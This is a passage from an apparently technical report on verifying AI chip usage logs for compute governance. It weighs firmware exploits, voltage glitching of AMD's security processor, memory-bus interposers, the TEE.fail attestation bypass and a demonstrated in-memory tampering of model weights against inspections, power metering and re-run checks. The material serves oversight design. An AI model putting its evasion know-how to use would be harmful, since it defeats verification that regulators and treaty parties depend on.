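Monitoring software is another weak point. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter, which passes on the readings DCGM collects. An attacker could crash it without logging in, and hundreds of GPU servers were exposed. If a usage log depended on this software, an owner could leave it unpatched and blame outsiders for missing entries. Counting every gap as if the chip had run at peak speed would remove that incentive.

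In October 2026, Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presented a more direct attack on a running AI system. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, had developed the attack with Nvidia. The Taipei reporter 何 (2026) describes two demonstrations in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. The researchers changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They also got an altered model to advise a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

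Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and could work on other companies' hardware too. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory-access protections can block them.

*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that the host is the easiest target, but attackers can also get in through firmware, memory controllers and management processors. The weights were changed after they had passed verification. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" between what a machine loaded and what it is running (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026).

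The demonstrations changed a model's weights, not a counter or a signing key, so they don't show that anyone can falsify a usage log this way. But a running FLOP total kept in ordinary GPU memory would face the same risk as the weights, so it belongs in a register or a small on-chip memory that only the logger can write to.

### Where security has held up better

Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in iPhones, is the usual example of one that has held up well. In 2019 a researcher published an unpatchable boot-ROM flaw in iPhones from the 4S to the X. The flaw gave attackers control of the main processor but did not by itself break the enclave. But in 2020 the Pangu team presented an attack on the enclave's secure boot that worked on some older chips.

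Games consoles are a better comparison for AI chips than phones are. Phone owners generally want the enclave to work, but console makers have to protect their machines from owners who want to run pirated games. Microsoft designed the Xbox One with such owners in mind, and for more than a decade nobody published a software-only break of its boot ROM. In 2024 a researcher ran unapproved code in the part of the system that handles apps, but this did not defeat the console's main protections.

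Microsoft also sold owners an official way to run their own programs, which removed one reason to attack the console. A company trying to hide a training run would have a much stronger motive than most hobbyists.

The open designs have a shorter history. NCC Group reviewed Caliptra in 2023, before chipmakers built its boot ROM into products, so the project could still correct errors in it. Dell's Chromebooks with OpenTitan went on sale only recently, so a lack of known breaks is weak evidence of how well the chip will withstand attacks.

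### One flaw for every chip

Rohlf (2024), a security researcher writing about on-chip enforcement of export controls, argues that what matters is the cost of defeating each chip, and that the total cost should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. The argument also applies to logging. A memory error in shared firmware could let one attack work on every chip, whereas extracting a unique secret from each chip with special equipment would cost far more.

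Let F be the cost of developing an attack, v the extra cost of using it on one chip, and n the number of chips:

Cost per chip = F / n + v

Suppose a software exploit costs $5 million to develop and $10 per chip to use, while a physical attack costs $1 million to develop and $10,000 per chip.

| Number of chips | Software attack, per chip | Physical attack, per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $50,010 | $20,000 |
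| 10,000 | $510 | $10,100 |
| 100,000 | $60 | $10,010 |

These prices are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. The software attack becomes very cheap on the large clusters that regulators care about most.

Rohlf also expects a determined state to extract the firmware, search it for flaws and try to steal the source code. He doubts patching will go smoothly when the adversary has the device, and concludes that the mechanism must be "near perfect" to have long-term value. He takes little reassurance from the Secure Enclave, because a state would spend far more on evading export controls than anyone spends on unlocking an iPhone.

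One reply is that a general flaw is much less likely if the code is small, open and verified. Outsiders can examine a logger of only a few kilobytes line by line, and mathematicians or software can prove that it follows its specification. Keeping the source code secret mostly hinders friendly reviewers if a state can get it anyway.

The five breaks only partly support this reply. A programming language that prevents memory errors, such as the Rust used for Caliptra's firmware, would probably have stopped the Tegra error and the Intel buffer overflows. It would not have stopped Intel's boot-ROM error, because the hardware's protection was off.

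A proof that AMD's microcode check followed its specification would not have revealed the mistake either, because the specification itself called for the wrong function. An outside cryptographer with access to the design might well have recognised the published key. A logger needs both open review and formal proof because they catch different errors.

Making firmware open source is not enough to secure it. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in implementations of OpenBMC, an open-source project for server controllers, including a way to bypass the login. Such controllers have network services, user accounts and many commands, none of which a logger needs.

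"Near perfect" also seems too high a standard for a usage log. A smuggler who defeats an export lock can keep using the chip even if everyone finds out, but a company or government that wants to appear compliant has to keep its exploit secret, and so do the engineers who installed it on thousands of machines. A later leak could expose years of false reports. Rohlf's argument is still a good reason not to rely on signatures alone.

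### How AI changes the odds

AI models now find software flaws quickly and cheaply, which mainly reduces F, the cost of developing the software exploit. If F fell from $5 million to $50,000, an attack on 10,000 chips would cost about $15 per chip instead of $510. The physical attack would still cost at least $10,000 per chip. Keeping firmware closed would also offer less protection, because models can help attackers reconstruct how it works.

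Defenders can use the same AI models before they manufacture a chip. They can search a small logger for errors and write computer-checked proofs about it, work whose cost would have been hard to justify a few years ago. CNAS recommended government red-teaming, bug bounties and a public prize for breaking the security features of existing AI chips, and AI makes all of these more productive. Large, old firmware such as Nvidia's resource manager benefits less, because developers still have to fix the flaws they find and retest the firmware.

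Code that can't be changed becomes easier to attack as AI models improve. Designers who finalise a boot ROM in 2027 can test it only with the models available then, but an owner could still be attacking it in 2031 with newer ones. The signature algorithm could also become a weak point. Constantin (2026) reports that AI companies told the US National Security Agency they could plausibly break encryption with more compute. If a future model broke the logger's signature algorithm, owners could forge log entries without finding any flaw in the chip. A logger that might stay in use for five years should therefore support a second, unrelated signature algorithm from the start, including in the boot ROM that checks its updates.

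## How well do counters and keys withstand physical attack?

An owner who can't find a flaw in the logger's firmware can attack the hardware. Researchers have extracted identity keys from AMD and Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and in one case about $42. Counters look safer than keys, mainly because an owner would have to keep falsifying a counter but only has to steal a key once. No known defence stops every physical attack, so trusting a usage log also requires inspectors who can recognise altered hardware.

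### Ways to attack a chip

| Attack | How it works | What it mainly threatens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power or electromagnetic leakage | The attacker measures a chip's power use or emissions while it signs, and infers the key from small variations | The signing key |
| Voltage or clock faults | A brief disturbance makes a processor skip an instruction or get it wrong | The check on firmware |
| Laser or electromagnetic faults | A pulse disturbs one small area of the chip | The check on firmware, or bits in the counter |
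| Probing and circuit editing | The attacker opens the package and reads, cuts or joins tiny wires | The key, or the wire that carries the count |
| Device on the memory bus | Hardware between the processor and its memory records or redirects data | Keys and totals held in outside memory |

Voltage, clock, laser and electromagnetic pulses are all forms of fault injection, which means disturbing a chip so that it makes a useful error.

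Fault injection is a poor way to falsify a count. Suppose the invented accelerator has a fixed counter that records single operations and rises by 2.95 × 10^17 every ten minutes. A fault that flipped the bit worth 2^58 from one to zero would erase 2.88 × 10^17 operations, nearly all of the interval's count, and the next reading would still be slightly higher than the last. Erasing a higher bit would make the count fall, which the verifier would notice. To hide a fifth of the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP run, the owner would need more than eight million such faults in four weeks, each at the right moment.

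To get past the firmware check, the owner has to induce a fault successfully only once each time the chip starts. After that, false firmware can write whatever total the owner wants. An owner who copies the signing key can sign false logs without the chip.

An edit to the counter's wiring would also last, but it takes a laboratory and has to be done chip by chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that the microscopes and ion beams for this work are getting cheaper. Smaller circuits and extra layers of wiring make it harder for an attacker to find the right wire, but also harder for an inspector to spot a change.

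### Voltage faults on AMD's security processor

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren et al., 2021) describes the best-documented fault attack, which targets the AMD Secure Processor, the root of trust in AMD's server chips. When the processor starts, its permanent boot code loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard, checks that the key is AMD's, and uses it to verify the remaining firmware. The researchers substituted their own key and briefly lowered the voltage while the boot code was checking it. Occasionally the processor accepted their key and ran their code.

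The attack required only a microcontroller for about $30 and a flash programmer for about $12. Only one attempt in every 500 to 800 succeeded, but the equipment could restart the machine and try again about 1,100 times an hour without supervision. The average wait for a successful attempt ranged from 13.5 minutes on the first generation of EPYC chips to 46.5 minutes on the third. Preparing the third-generation machine took less than four hours.

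The team then extracted the secrets behind the chips' attestation keys. On the third generation, AMD had tied these keys to firmware version numbers so that an update would make a stolen key useless. The team gave their own firmware the highest possible version number, 255, and the chip handed over secrets from which they could calculate its key for every version. (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) later reached the root secret of the same generation with software alone.)

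Buhren and Krachenfels recommend tying keys to a hash of the firmware instead, as DICE does. But if a fault made the chip skip the step that blocks access to the device secret, the owner could calculate the logger's key for any firmware version.

Two years later, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, used the same weakness to attack AMD's firmware TPM, a program on the security processor that guards secrets such as disk-encryption keys. The TPM stores its data on the motherboard's flash chip, encrypted with keys derived from a secret unique to the processor. With less than $200 of equipment and two to three hours of access, the team recovered that secret and could read everything the TPM had stored. Repeating the attack on the same machine took about 15 minutes. The researchers say AMD can't easily fix the chips already sold, because a fix means changing the hardware or the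 permanent boot code.

If an accelerator keeps its running total in a separate memory chip and protects it with a similar secret, an owner who extracts that secret could write back a lower total, correctly encrypted and authenticated.

The results also suggest that physical attacks can cost less than the $10,000 per chip in the earlier example. At three hours per machine and $100 an hour, labor would cost $300 per machine. Attacking 10,000 machines would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 person-years. Ansari is right that editing circuits doesn't scale to thousands of chips, but attaching a small device to a circuit board might. Keeping the attack secret would be harder, because a team of technicians would know about it. It is also unclear how well the method would work on accelerators, because both teams tested only AMD's processors.

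### Devices on the memory bus

Confidential computing encrypts data moving between a server's processor and its main memory. Current server processors use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. Someone who records the traffic can gradually learn which encrypted values correspond to which data, without breaking the cipher. Intel's earlier protection for PCs avoided this weakness, but it could cover only 512 MB of memory, and servers needed about a terabyte.

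*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could learn secrets from the pattern of memory addresses. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that the equipment was usually estimated to cost about $170,000. In the autumn of 2025, three attacks sharply reduced that cost. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket.

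| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the interposer does | Records encrypted data | Makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory | Records encrypted data |
| Outcome | Attestation key for Intel's SGX | Protected data from Intel and AMD servers | Attestation key for Intel's SGX and TDX, and a signing key from a protected AMD virtual machine |

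WireTap's developers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breaches confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity. Against a usage log, WireTap could expose the signing key, and Battering RAM could replace a running total with an old one. KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM, says the attack bypassed fixes that Intel and AMD had introduced after an earlier attack by the same team. SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can stop Battering RAM.

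A logger can avoid these attacks by keeping its key and total in memory on the chip. The H100's memory is also harder to reach than a server's, because it is inside the processor's package and has no socket.

### How TEE.fail got past Nvidia's attestation

TEE.fail defeated the check that customers rely on when they rent an Nvidia GPU, without extracting any key from the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a customer checks a signed statement from the CPU and another from the GPU. The CPU's statement describes the protected virtual machine that runs the customer's program, and the GPU's describes the state of the GPU.

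Chuang and colleagues got false evidence through both checks:

1. They recovered an Intel attestation key from a server that Intel's service rated as fully up to date.
2. They used the key to sign a false statement that their software was running in a protected virtual machine.
3. They obtained a genuine attestation report from an Nvidia GPU in another computer.
4. They presented the two statements together and ran the program without any protection.

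Step 3 worked because Nvidia's report doesn't specify which virtual machine the GPU is serving, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. An uncompromised CPU would not have signed a statement supporting a borrowed report, but the attackers could now sign the CPU's statement themselves.

A usage entry signed inside the GPU would still be trustworthy after this attack, because the GPU's key stayed secret. The attack would undermine a logger running in a confidential virtual machine on the host, because trust in that logger depends on the CPU's attestation key.

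### The chipmakers' answer

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection for virtual machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. After the Battering RAM attack, however, Intel pointed customers to an additional memory-encryption feature on some Xeons and advised them to secure their machines physically.

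This position is reasonable for cloud computing. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's system, says that customers trust the cloud company not to attack the silicon, even though they don't trust the software it runs. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. For a usage log, however, the company guarding the chips may be the one cheating. Research on AI attestation often makes the same assumption. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of large AI models, leaves memory-bus devices and physically swapped GPUs out of its threat model.

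The underlying weakness remained in September 2026, when *TEE Anchor* (2026) reported that fixing it would require changes to the CPU's encryption hardware. Users have responded by checking where a machine is. According to Chuang and colleagues, some services now accept only machines in known cloud data centres, or only CPUs on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation running a machine formally endorse it.

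A regulator would have little reason to trust an endorsement from the owner. An endorsement from an independent party that guards the building or inspects the servers could be much stronger evidence, but the verifier would then have to trust that party as well as the chip.

### Defences inside the chip

The simplest protection for the count is a second counter in another part of the chip, with a circuit that compares the two. If a laser pulse changed a bit in one counter, the other would still be correct, and the circuit would detect the mismatch. But it would miss an error if both counters received the same false signal, and a dip in a shared power supply might disturb both in the same way. Separate power supplies and separate connections to the arithmetic units would make the counters more independent.

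Lockstep processors apply the same idea to firmware. Two copies of a core run the same program, and a circuit stops them if their results differ. Designers often run one copy a few cycles behind the other, so that a single disturbance hits them at different points in the program. Doubling a small metering core would add very little chip area. However, attackers can then target the comparison circuit, and lockstep does not stop a key from leaking through power use.

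Glitch sensors are designed to detect abnormal voltage or timing. Buhren and Krachenfels describe an Nvidia patent in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor one another and raise an alarm. They think the approach is promising but warn that some disturbances could cause an error without triggering a given sensor. Jacob and colleagues note that Intel has built detection circuits into its own security processor. Encrypting the commands that set the voltage wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can replace the voltage regulator. Even if the regulator were moved onto the chip, an attacker could use electromagnetic pulses instead.

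Firmware can add protection by repeating important checks and by representing "accept" and "reject" with values that differ in many bits, so that a small error can't turn one into the other. These measures slow a program down, but that hardly matters for a logger that writes one entry every ten minutes.

The restart counter from the fixed-meter design could also reveal a fault attack. Each failed attempt on AMD's processor required a restart. On the third generation, an attack took 46.5 minutes on average to succeed, or roughly 850 restarts at 1,100 attempts an hour. An accelerator in normal use might restart once a day. If the hardware recorded each restart before running any firmware, most successful attacks would leave a large jump in the log. To hide the attack, the owner would have to disable the restart counter too, for example by cutting off the high voltage that sets its antifuses.

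Signing less often limits leakage, because many power-analysis attacks combine measurements from a large number of signatures. A chip that signs once a day produces about 1,800 signatures in five years, compared with 263,000 if it signs every entry. The owner must not be able to request extra signatures. Some attacks need very little data, however, and TEE.fail recovered Intel's key from a single signing operation. The signing circuit therefore also needs to hide its intermediate results, for instance by mixing random values into each calculation.

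### Enclosures that erase keys

Designers can also try to keep attackers away from the chip. One option is a shield, a mesh of fine wires over a die or around a whole device, with a sensor that detects any cut or rerouted wire. O'Gara and colleagues describe another system, which fills an enclosure with radio waves and monitors their reflections for changes. Either system can erase the signing key when it detects an intrusion, as some commercial security modules already do.

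Erasing the key is a good response to tampering because it keeps an attacker from using the key to forge log entries. It leaves a gap in the log instead, and the verifier can count that time as if the chip had run at peak speed. A usage log doesn't need more drastic responses, such as a layer of reactive particles that destroys the chip.

A detector needs power, so an owner might drain its battery before opening the enclosure. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, can avoid this problem by deriving a key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. If those differences are in the enclosure, drilling through it changes them, and the device can no longer calculate the key that unlocks its secrets. PUFs based on a chip's memory cells are more common, but they don't protect anything outside those cells. Both kinds still need active protection while the machine is running,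 because the key is then in use.

Accelerators are hard to enclose. They use hundreds of watts, so the enclosure has to release heat while still keeping probes out. Technicians also need to replace failed parts. False alarms may be the biggest obstacle. If each of 10,000 accelerators averaged one false alarm every ten years, about 77 would lose their keys during a 28-day training run, and someone would have to inspect each one and certify a new key.

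A smaller enclosure around only the metering core and its key would avoid most of the heat. But if the core is a separate part, its connection to the counter would be outside the enclosure.

### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident hardware

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to alter it. Overlooking a single attack method is enough to miss this goal, and nobody has demonstrated tamper-proofing for an accelerator in the hands of a hostile state. Tamper evidence only has to make cheating too risky for an owner who wants to appear compliant.

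Evidence of tampering has to remain after the attack ends. An owner could remove an interposer before the inspectors arrive, and the processor would show no marks. Jacob and colleagues used spring-loaded pins that made soldering unnecessary. Seals would therefore have to cover the circuit board and its sockets as well as the chip, and the owner must not be able to copy or repair the seals.

Inspectors don't have to check every machine. Suppose that 1% of a very large stock of chips have been altered, and that an inspection always recognises an altered chip. The probability that n random inspections find at least one is

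P = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

If 1% of chips are altered, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips include none of them is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the chance of including at least one is about 95%. The size of the stock hardly matters, since the chance is also about 95% when 100 chips in a stock of 10,000 are altered.

If all chips do equal work, an owner who alters 1% of them can hide at most 1% of the work. To hide a fifth of a training run, the owner would have to alter at least a fifth of the chips, and altered chips would then be much easier for inspectors to find.

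| Share of chips altered, and most work they could hide | Inspections for a 95% chance, if every inspection recognises an altered chip | Inspections for a 95% chance, if half do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 20% | 14 | 29 |

The inspectors must choose the chips themselves, from a complete list, and reach them before the owner can swap them.

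The last column assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of success, as it would if inspectors sometimes overlooked a broken seal. If the owner has found an alteration that the inspection method can't detect, inspectors will miss it on every chip, and 5,990 inspections will be no better than 14. Before relying on the table, the verifier should have skilled attackers alter some sample chips and test whether its inspectors can identify them.

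## Can independent measurements reveal a false log?

An inspector who finds a broken seal knows that someone may have altered the chip, but not how much work it did. Estimating that takes a second measurement that the logger doesn't control. Computing always uses energy, memory traffic and time, whatever the log records, so measuring these can expose a busy chip that was logged as idle. Such measurements are much worse at detecting a log that omits a fifth of the work, because energy per operation varies by more than that even between correctly logged programs.

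### Checks inside the chip

The simplest comparison uses other readings from the same chip. A training run repeats nearly the same calculations thousands of times, so matrix instructions, memory traffic and energy should rise in roughly fixed proportions. If someone started multiplying the logged operation count by 0.8 halfway through a run, the energy and memory traffic per logged operation would both jump by 25%. If they did so from the first entry, there would be no jump, and the verifier would need to know the correct proportions in advance to detect the change.

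These readings may also pass through the same firmware. If that firmware multiplied all three by 0.8, their proportions would still look normal. The checks are therefore good at catching faults and clumsy tampering, but a compromised logger can defeat them. sept-usc's *Wave*, research code for overseeing AI models, collects FLOP-related readings on three Nvidia GPUs, including the H100. It requires Nvidia's developer profiler, so it is far from being a protected meter.

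### What a power meter can rule out

A meter on the power cable avoids the chip's firmware altogether. Besides a trusted meter, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* assumes that the declared work really ran. It then calculates how much undeclared work could have run alongside it:

E = r × D + q × X + B

E is the total energy, D the number of declared operations and X the number of undeclared ones. The energy per operation is r for declared work and q for undeclared work, and B is the overhead, such as idle power and cooling. The verifier knows E and D but only a range for r, q and B. An honest owner could have had a high r and a high B, so the verifier can raise an alarm only if E is above what those would explain. This gives

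X ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × D + (B_max − B_min)] / q_min

The undeclared work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The bound is the smaller of these two limits, in the worst case over all possible amounts of declared work. Its unit is one "machine", the number of declared-format operations the chip could perform at peak speed in the same period.

The ranges come from experiments on Nvidia's A100. Across 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location, an operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Number format made the biggest difference, a factor of 13.5. Within a single 16-bit format, the energy still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some data values make more of the circuit switch. Overhead was between 59.8 and 101 watts, depending on what the chip had just been doing.

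| What the verifier knows besides the power reading | Undeclared work it can't exclude |
| --- | --- |
| The declared work used a 16-bit format | 1.16 machines |
| The energy the declared work takes, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 machines |
| Any undeclared work resembles a transformer layer from the experiments | 0.071 machines |
| The chip was active throughout, which narrows the overhead | 0.059 machines |

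Each row includes the knowledge from the rows above it. The first figure can exceed one machine because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the undeclared work also had to be 16-bit, the figure would be 0.66.

The bound may be too pessimistic, since it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once. But in a direct test, two runs with the same declared work passed the same energy check, although one also contained undeclared work worth 0.41 machines. The most undeclared work that could escape a verifier with only the meter and the number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 machines.

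In the earlier example, the missing fifth of the training run amounts to about 0.1 machines, because the chips run at about half their peak speed. If the chips behaved like A100s, the measurements in the first two rows would be too weak to detect it. Those in the last two rows could detect it, but only if the hidden work resembled the transformer layers in the experiments. Even the second row's measurement requires knowing the chip's clock speed, which no outside party can currently verify. Without the clock speed, re-running the declared work leaves the bound on hidden work at about one machine.

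A power meter is more useful when a chip's whole log is missing. With no declared work, only the overhead is uncertain, and the formula limits hidden work to 0.26 machines, or about 0.05 if that work resembles a transformer layer. In the earlier example, the 2,000 chips the owner left out of the log were running at about 0.5 machines each, so the meter should detect them.

These figures may be optimistic for a real data centre. The experiments covered one GPU model and used energy readings from the chip's own counter, which may share the sampling errors of its power readings. An outside meter would also measure the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, and the calculation has not been extended to a building where many chips share cooling and power equipment.

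### Recognising training by its rhythm

A power meter can also show what kind of work is running. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a verifier could find this rhythm in a data centre whose operator claimed it was only serving users. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

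On simulated data, their method found at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1%. They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of windows, but the method still caught 87% of those runs within a day. In a test with a small language model, training with that disguise took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

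The main weakness is that the method has been tested only in simulation, not on a real data centre's meter. Other programs with a regular cycle can also trigger it, as can a GPU's own power management. For checking a usage log, the larger limitation is that the rhythm doesn't show how much training took place. It could contradict a log that shows no training, but not one that records a run at four-fifths of its true size, because a run of either size would have the same rhythm.

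### Testing the chip with puzzles

Monfared and colleagues tried a more active approach: the verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the answer is slow when the log shows the chip as idle, something else may be using the chip.

| Puzzle | What the GPU has to do | GPU tested | Effect of running a language model at the same time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash search | Try inputs until one has a hash below a target | T4 | A 7-billion-parameter model delayed answers more than a 1.1-billion one |
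| Sequential delay | Square large numbers repeatedly, with each step needing the previous result | T4 | Delays depended on how much the model used the ordinary arithmetic units |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply 32,768 × 32,768 matrices until a result meets a target | H100 | Larger models caused longer delays |
| Memory residency | Compute a hash using 60 GB of random data stored in the GPU's memory | H100 | A 72-billion-parameter model pushed some of the data out and delayed the answer |

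The memory puzzle gave the clearest signal. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory instead of the GPU's. The puzzle barely affected power use or the language model's speed, because the challenges came at random times up to two minutes apart, but it permanently takes up 60 GB of memory. The other three puzzles ran continuously, which raised power use and noticeably slowed the language model.

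Monfared and colleagues describe the results as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs". They set no threshold for a suspicious delay and measured no error rates. An identical GPU elsewhere could answer in place of the one under test. A delay shows competition for some part of the chip but can't be converted into a number of FLOP. The hash search is especially noisy because its solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Estimating the average time to within about 10% therefore takes around 100 answers.

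A verifier could test the counter and its conversion factor by fixing the number of matrix multiplications in the puzzle. Multiplying two 32,768 × 32,768 matrices takes 7.0 × 10^13 FLOP, so 1,000 such multiplications should add 7.0 × 10^16 FLOP to the log of an otherwise idle chip. If the log rose by only 5.6 × 10^16, a fifth of the work would be missing. The test would cover only the time when the puzzle was running.

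### Re-running a sample of the work

The verifier can apply the same idea to the training run itself by repeating short stretches of it. Given the same starting point and data, a repeated stretch should produce the same result apart from small rounding differences. Repeating the whole run would be expensive and wouldn't produce the same model, because training starts from random values.

In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer saved the model's state at regular points and published a hash of those states before the verifier chose random segments to re-run. The odds are the same as for random chip inspections, so if a fifth of the segments are fabricated, 14 checks give at least a 95% chance of catching one. In the earlier example, 14 ten-minute segments make up about 0.3% of the run, and 1,000 chips could repeat those segments in roughly a day if they ran as efficiently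 as the original cluster.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their system on networks with only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, so its performance on a frontier model is unknown. The system wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. Its statistical checks couldn't detect fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics, which left re-running segments as the only reliable test. An older method, proof-of-learning, also re-ran segments, but researchers later found ways to fake its records with less computation than honest training requires.

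*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore requires that the declared work produce the claimed result and that nobody could feasibly make such a declaration without doing the work. Faking would be harder if the starting values and data order had to be random, and if the owner had only limited computing available to create a fake.

A successful re-run shows that the declared work took place, which sets a minimum for the true total. It also gives the verifier an operation count to compare with the usage log for the same period. If the log is a fifth too low throughout, re-running a single segment could reveal it.

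To detect undeclared work, which re-running declared work would miss, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes checking that all declared workloads add up to the data centre's full capacity. If the check counted FLOP, even an honest owner's total would fall well short of capacity, because chips rarely reach their peak speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead suggests accounting for chip-hours and re-running samples in a data centre that both sides trust.

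*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (Cankaya et al., 2026) proposes network taps that could help reveal a false log. The taps would record a hash of everything entering or leaving the cluster, so an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hash. An owner might still run undeclared work, but would find it hard to get the results out.

### Making the calibration checkable

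All these comparisons need reference values, such as how many operations a test contains and how long it should take. If one side supplies these values, the other must be able to check them. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) links every published benchmark figure by hash to the observations behind it. Anyone with the archive can recompute the figures and detect later changes.

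The verifier also checks the calculations without repeating them in full. To test whether C is the product of matrices A and B, it picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. With eight random vectors, the chance of missing a wrong answer is at most 1 in 256. For 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, the eight checks take roughly 680 times fewer operations than repeating the multiplication. The vectors must not be known in advance. When they were, a result that was wrong by half its size passed the test. Deriving the vectors from a hash of the answer fixed this.

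Reference values for numerical results carry over to other GPUs better than those for speed. On an H200, Alpay and Başaran reproduced all 20 rounding-error levels recorded for a retired GPU of a different design, but none of its eight speeds. Two GPUs of the same model gave identical results on deterministic calculations but differed by 2.6% in 16-bit speed.

A difference that small would still allow a useful time check. If a segment took ten minutes on the owner's chips but only eight on the verifier's identical ones, a fifth of the owner's time would need explaining. There might be an innocent cause, such as network delays or failing parts.

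Like a signature on a log, the hashes don't show that a speed or energy reading was correct when it was recorded. Alpay and Başaran assume that nobody has physically tampered with the machine that produced the record. Both sides should therefore witness the original measurements used to calibrate a usage log.

### Reconciling a log with an energy reading

Suppose an A100 logs 7.5 × 10^16 FLOP in ten minutes, all in a 16-bit format, but really performs 9.4 × 10^16. A trusted meter shows an average of 250 watts, or 150,000 joules over the ten minutes. The overhead of 59.8 to 101 watts uses 35,880 to 60,600 joules, leaving 89,400 to 114,120 joules for computing.

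The most expensive 16-bit operations in the A100 experiments took 2.19 picojoules. An extra operation of the cheapest kind took 0.76. (The 1.10 picojoules given earlier includes a share of the chip's standing power, so using it here would make the upper limit too low.) The true amount of work is therefore between

89,400 / (2.19 × 10^−12) ≈ 4.1 × 10^16 FLOP

and

114,120 / (0.76 × 10^−12) ≈ 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP.

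The logged figure fits easily within the upper limit, and a figure twice as large would also fit. If the chip might also have done 8-bit work, the limit would rise to 2.2 × 10^17 operations.

Better information narrows the range. Suppose the verifier re-runs the declared work at the right clock speed and finds that it takes 1.10 to 1.15 picojoules per operation. The logged work then accounts for 82,500 to 86,250 joules, and undeclared work has to account for the rest. If the verifier can also measure the overhead directly, to within a range of 8.5 watts around 75, the result narrows further. The last column of the table scales the results up to a run on about 32,000 such chips over 28 days, with a logged total of 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP and a true total of 1.2 × 10^25.

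| What the verifier uses | True work of one chip in ten minutes (FLOP) | True work of the whole run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak speed only | 0 to 18.7 × 10^16 | 0 to 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Energy reading | 4.1 to 15.0 × 10^16 | 0.52 to 1.92 × 10^25 |
| Energy reading and re-run | 7.6 to 11.7 × 10^16 | 0.98 to 1.49 × 10^25 |
| Energy reading, re-run and measured overhead | 8.2 to 10.8 × 10^16 | 1.05 to 1.38 × 10^25 |

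With the re-run, the logged work can no longer account for all the energy, but the unexplained part could be as little as 5 watts out of 250. A 5% meter error would be more than twice that. The entire range is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 only in the last row, which depends on a trusted overhead measurement that isn't available today.

Measuring more chips for longer wouldn't help much, because it would average out random errors in the meter but not reduce the uncertainty about how much energy each operation takes.

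## How could rival governments each check the logging firmware?

Energy readings give only a rough idea of a training run's size, so a verifier would still depend mainly on the log and the firmware that writes it. A treaty would involve several verifiers who distrust one another. The chip's owner may want a log that understates the chip's use. The chipmaker's home government may want firmware that undercounts at home, or that can track or disable a rival's chips, and the rival may want the same advantages for itself. Each party therefore needs to check the logger independently. Good methods exist for checking software, but methods for checking silicon have been shown to work reliably only on chips with much larger features than current accelerators.

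### The H20 dispute

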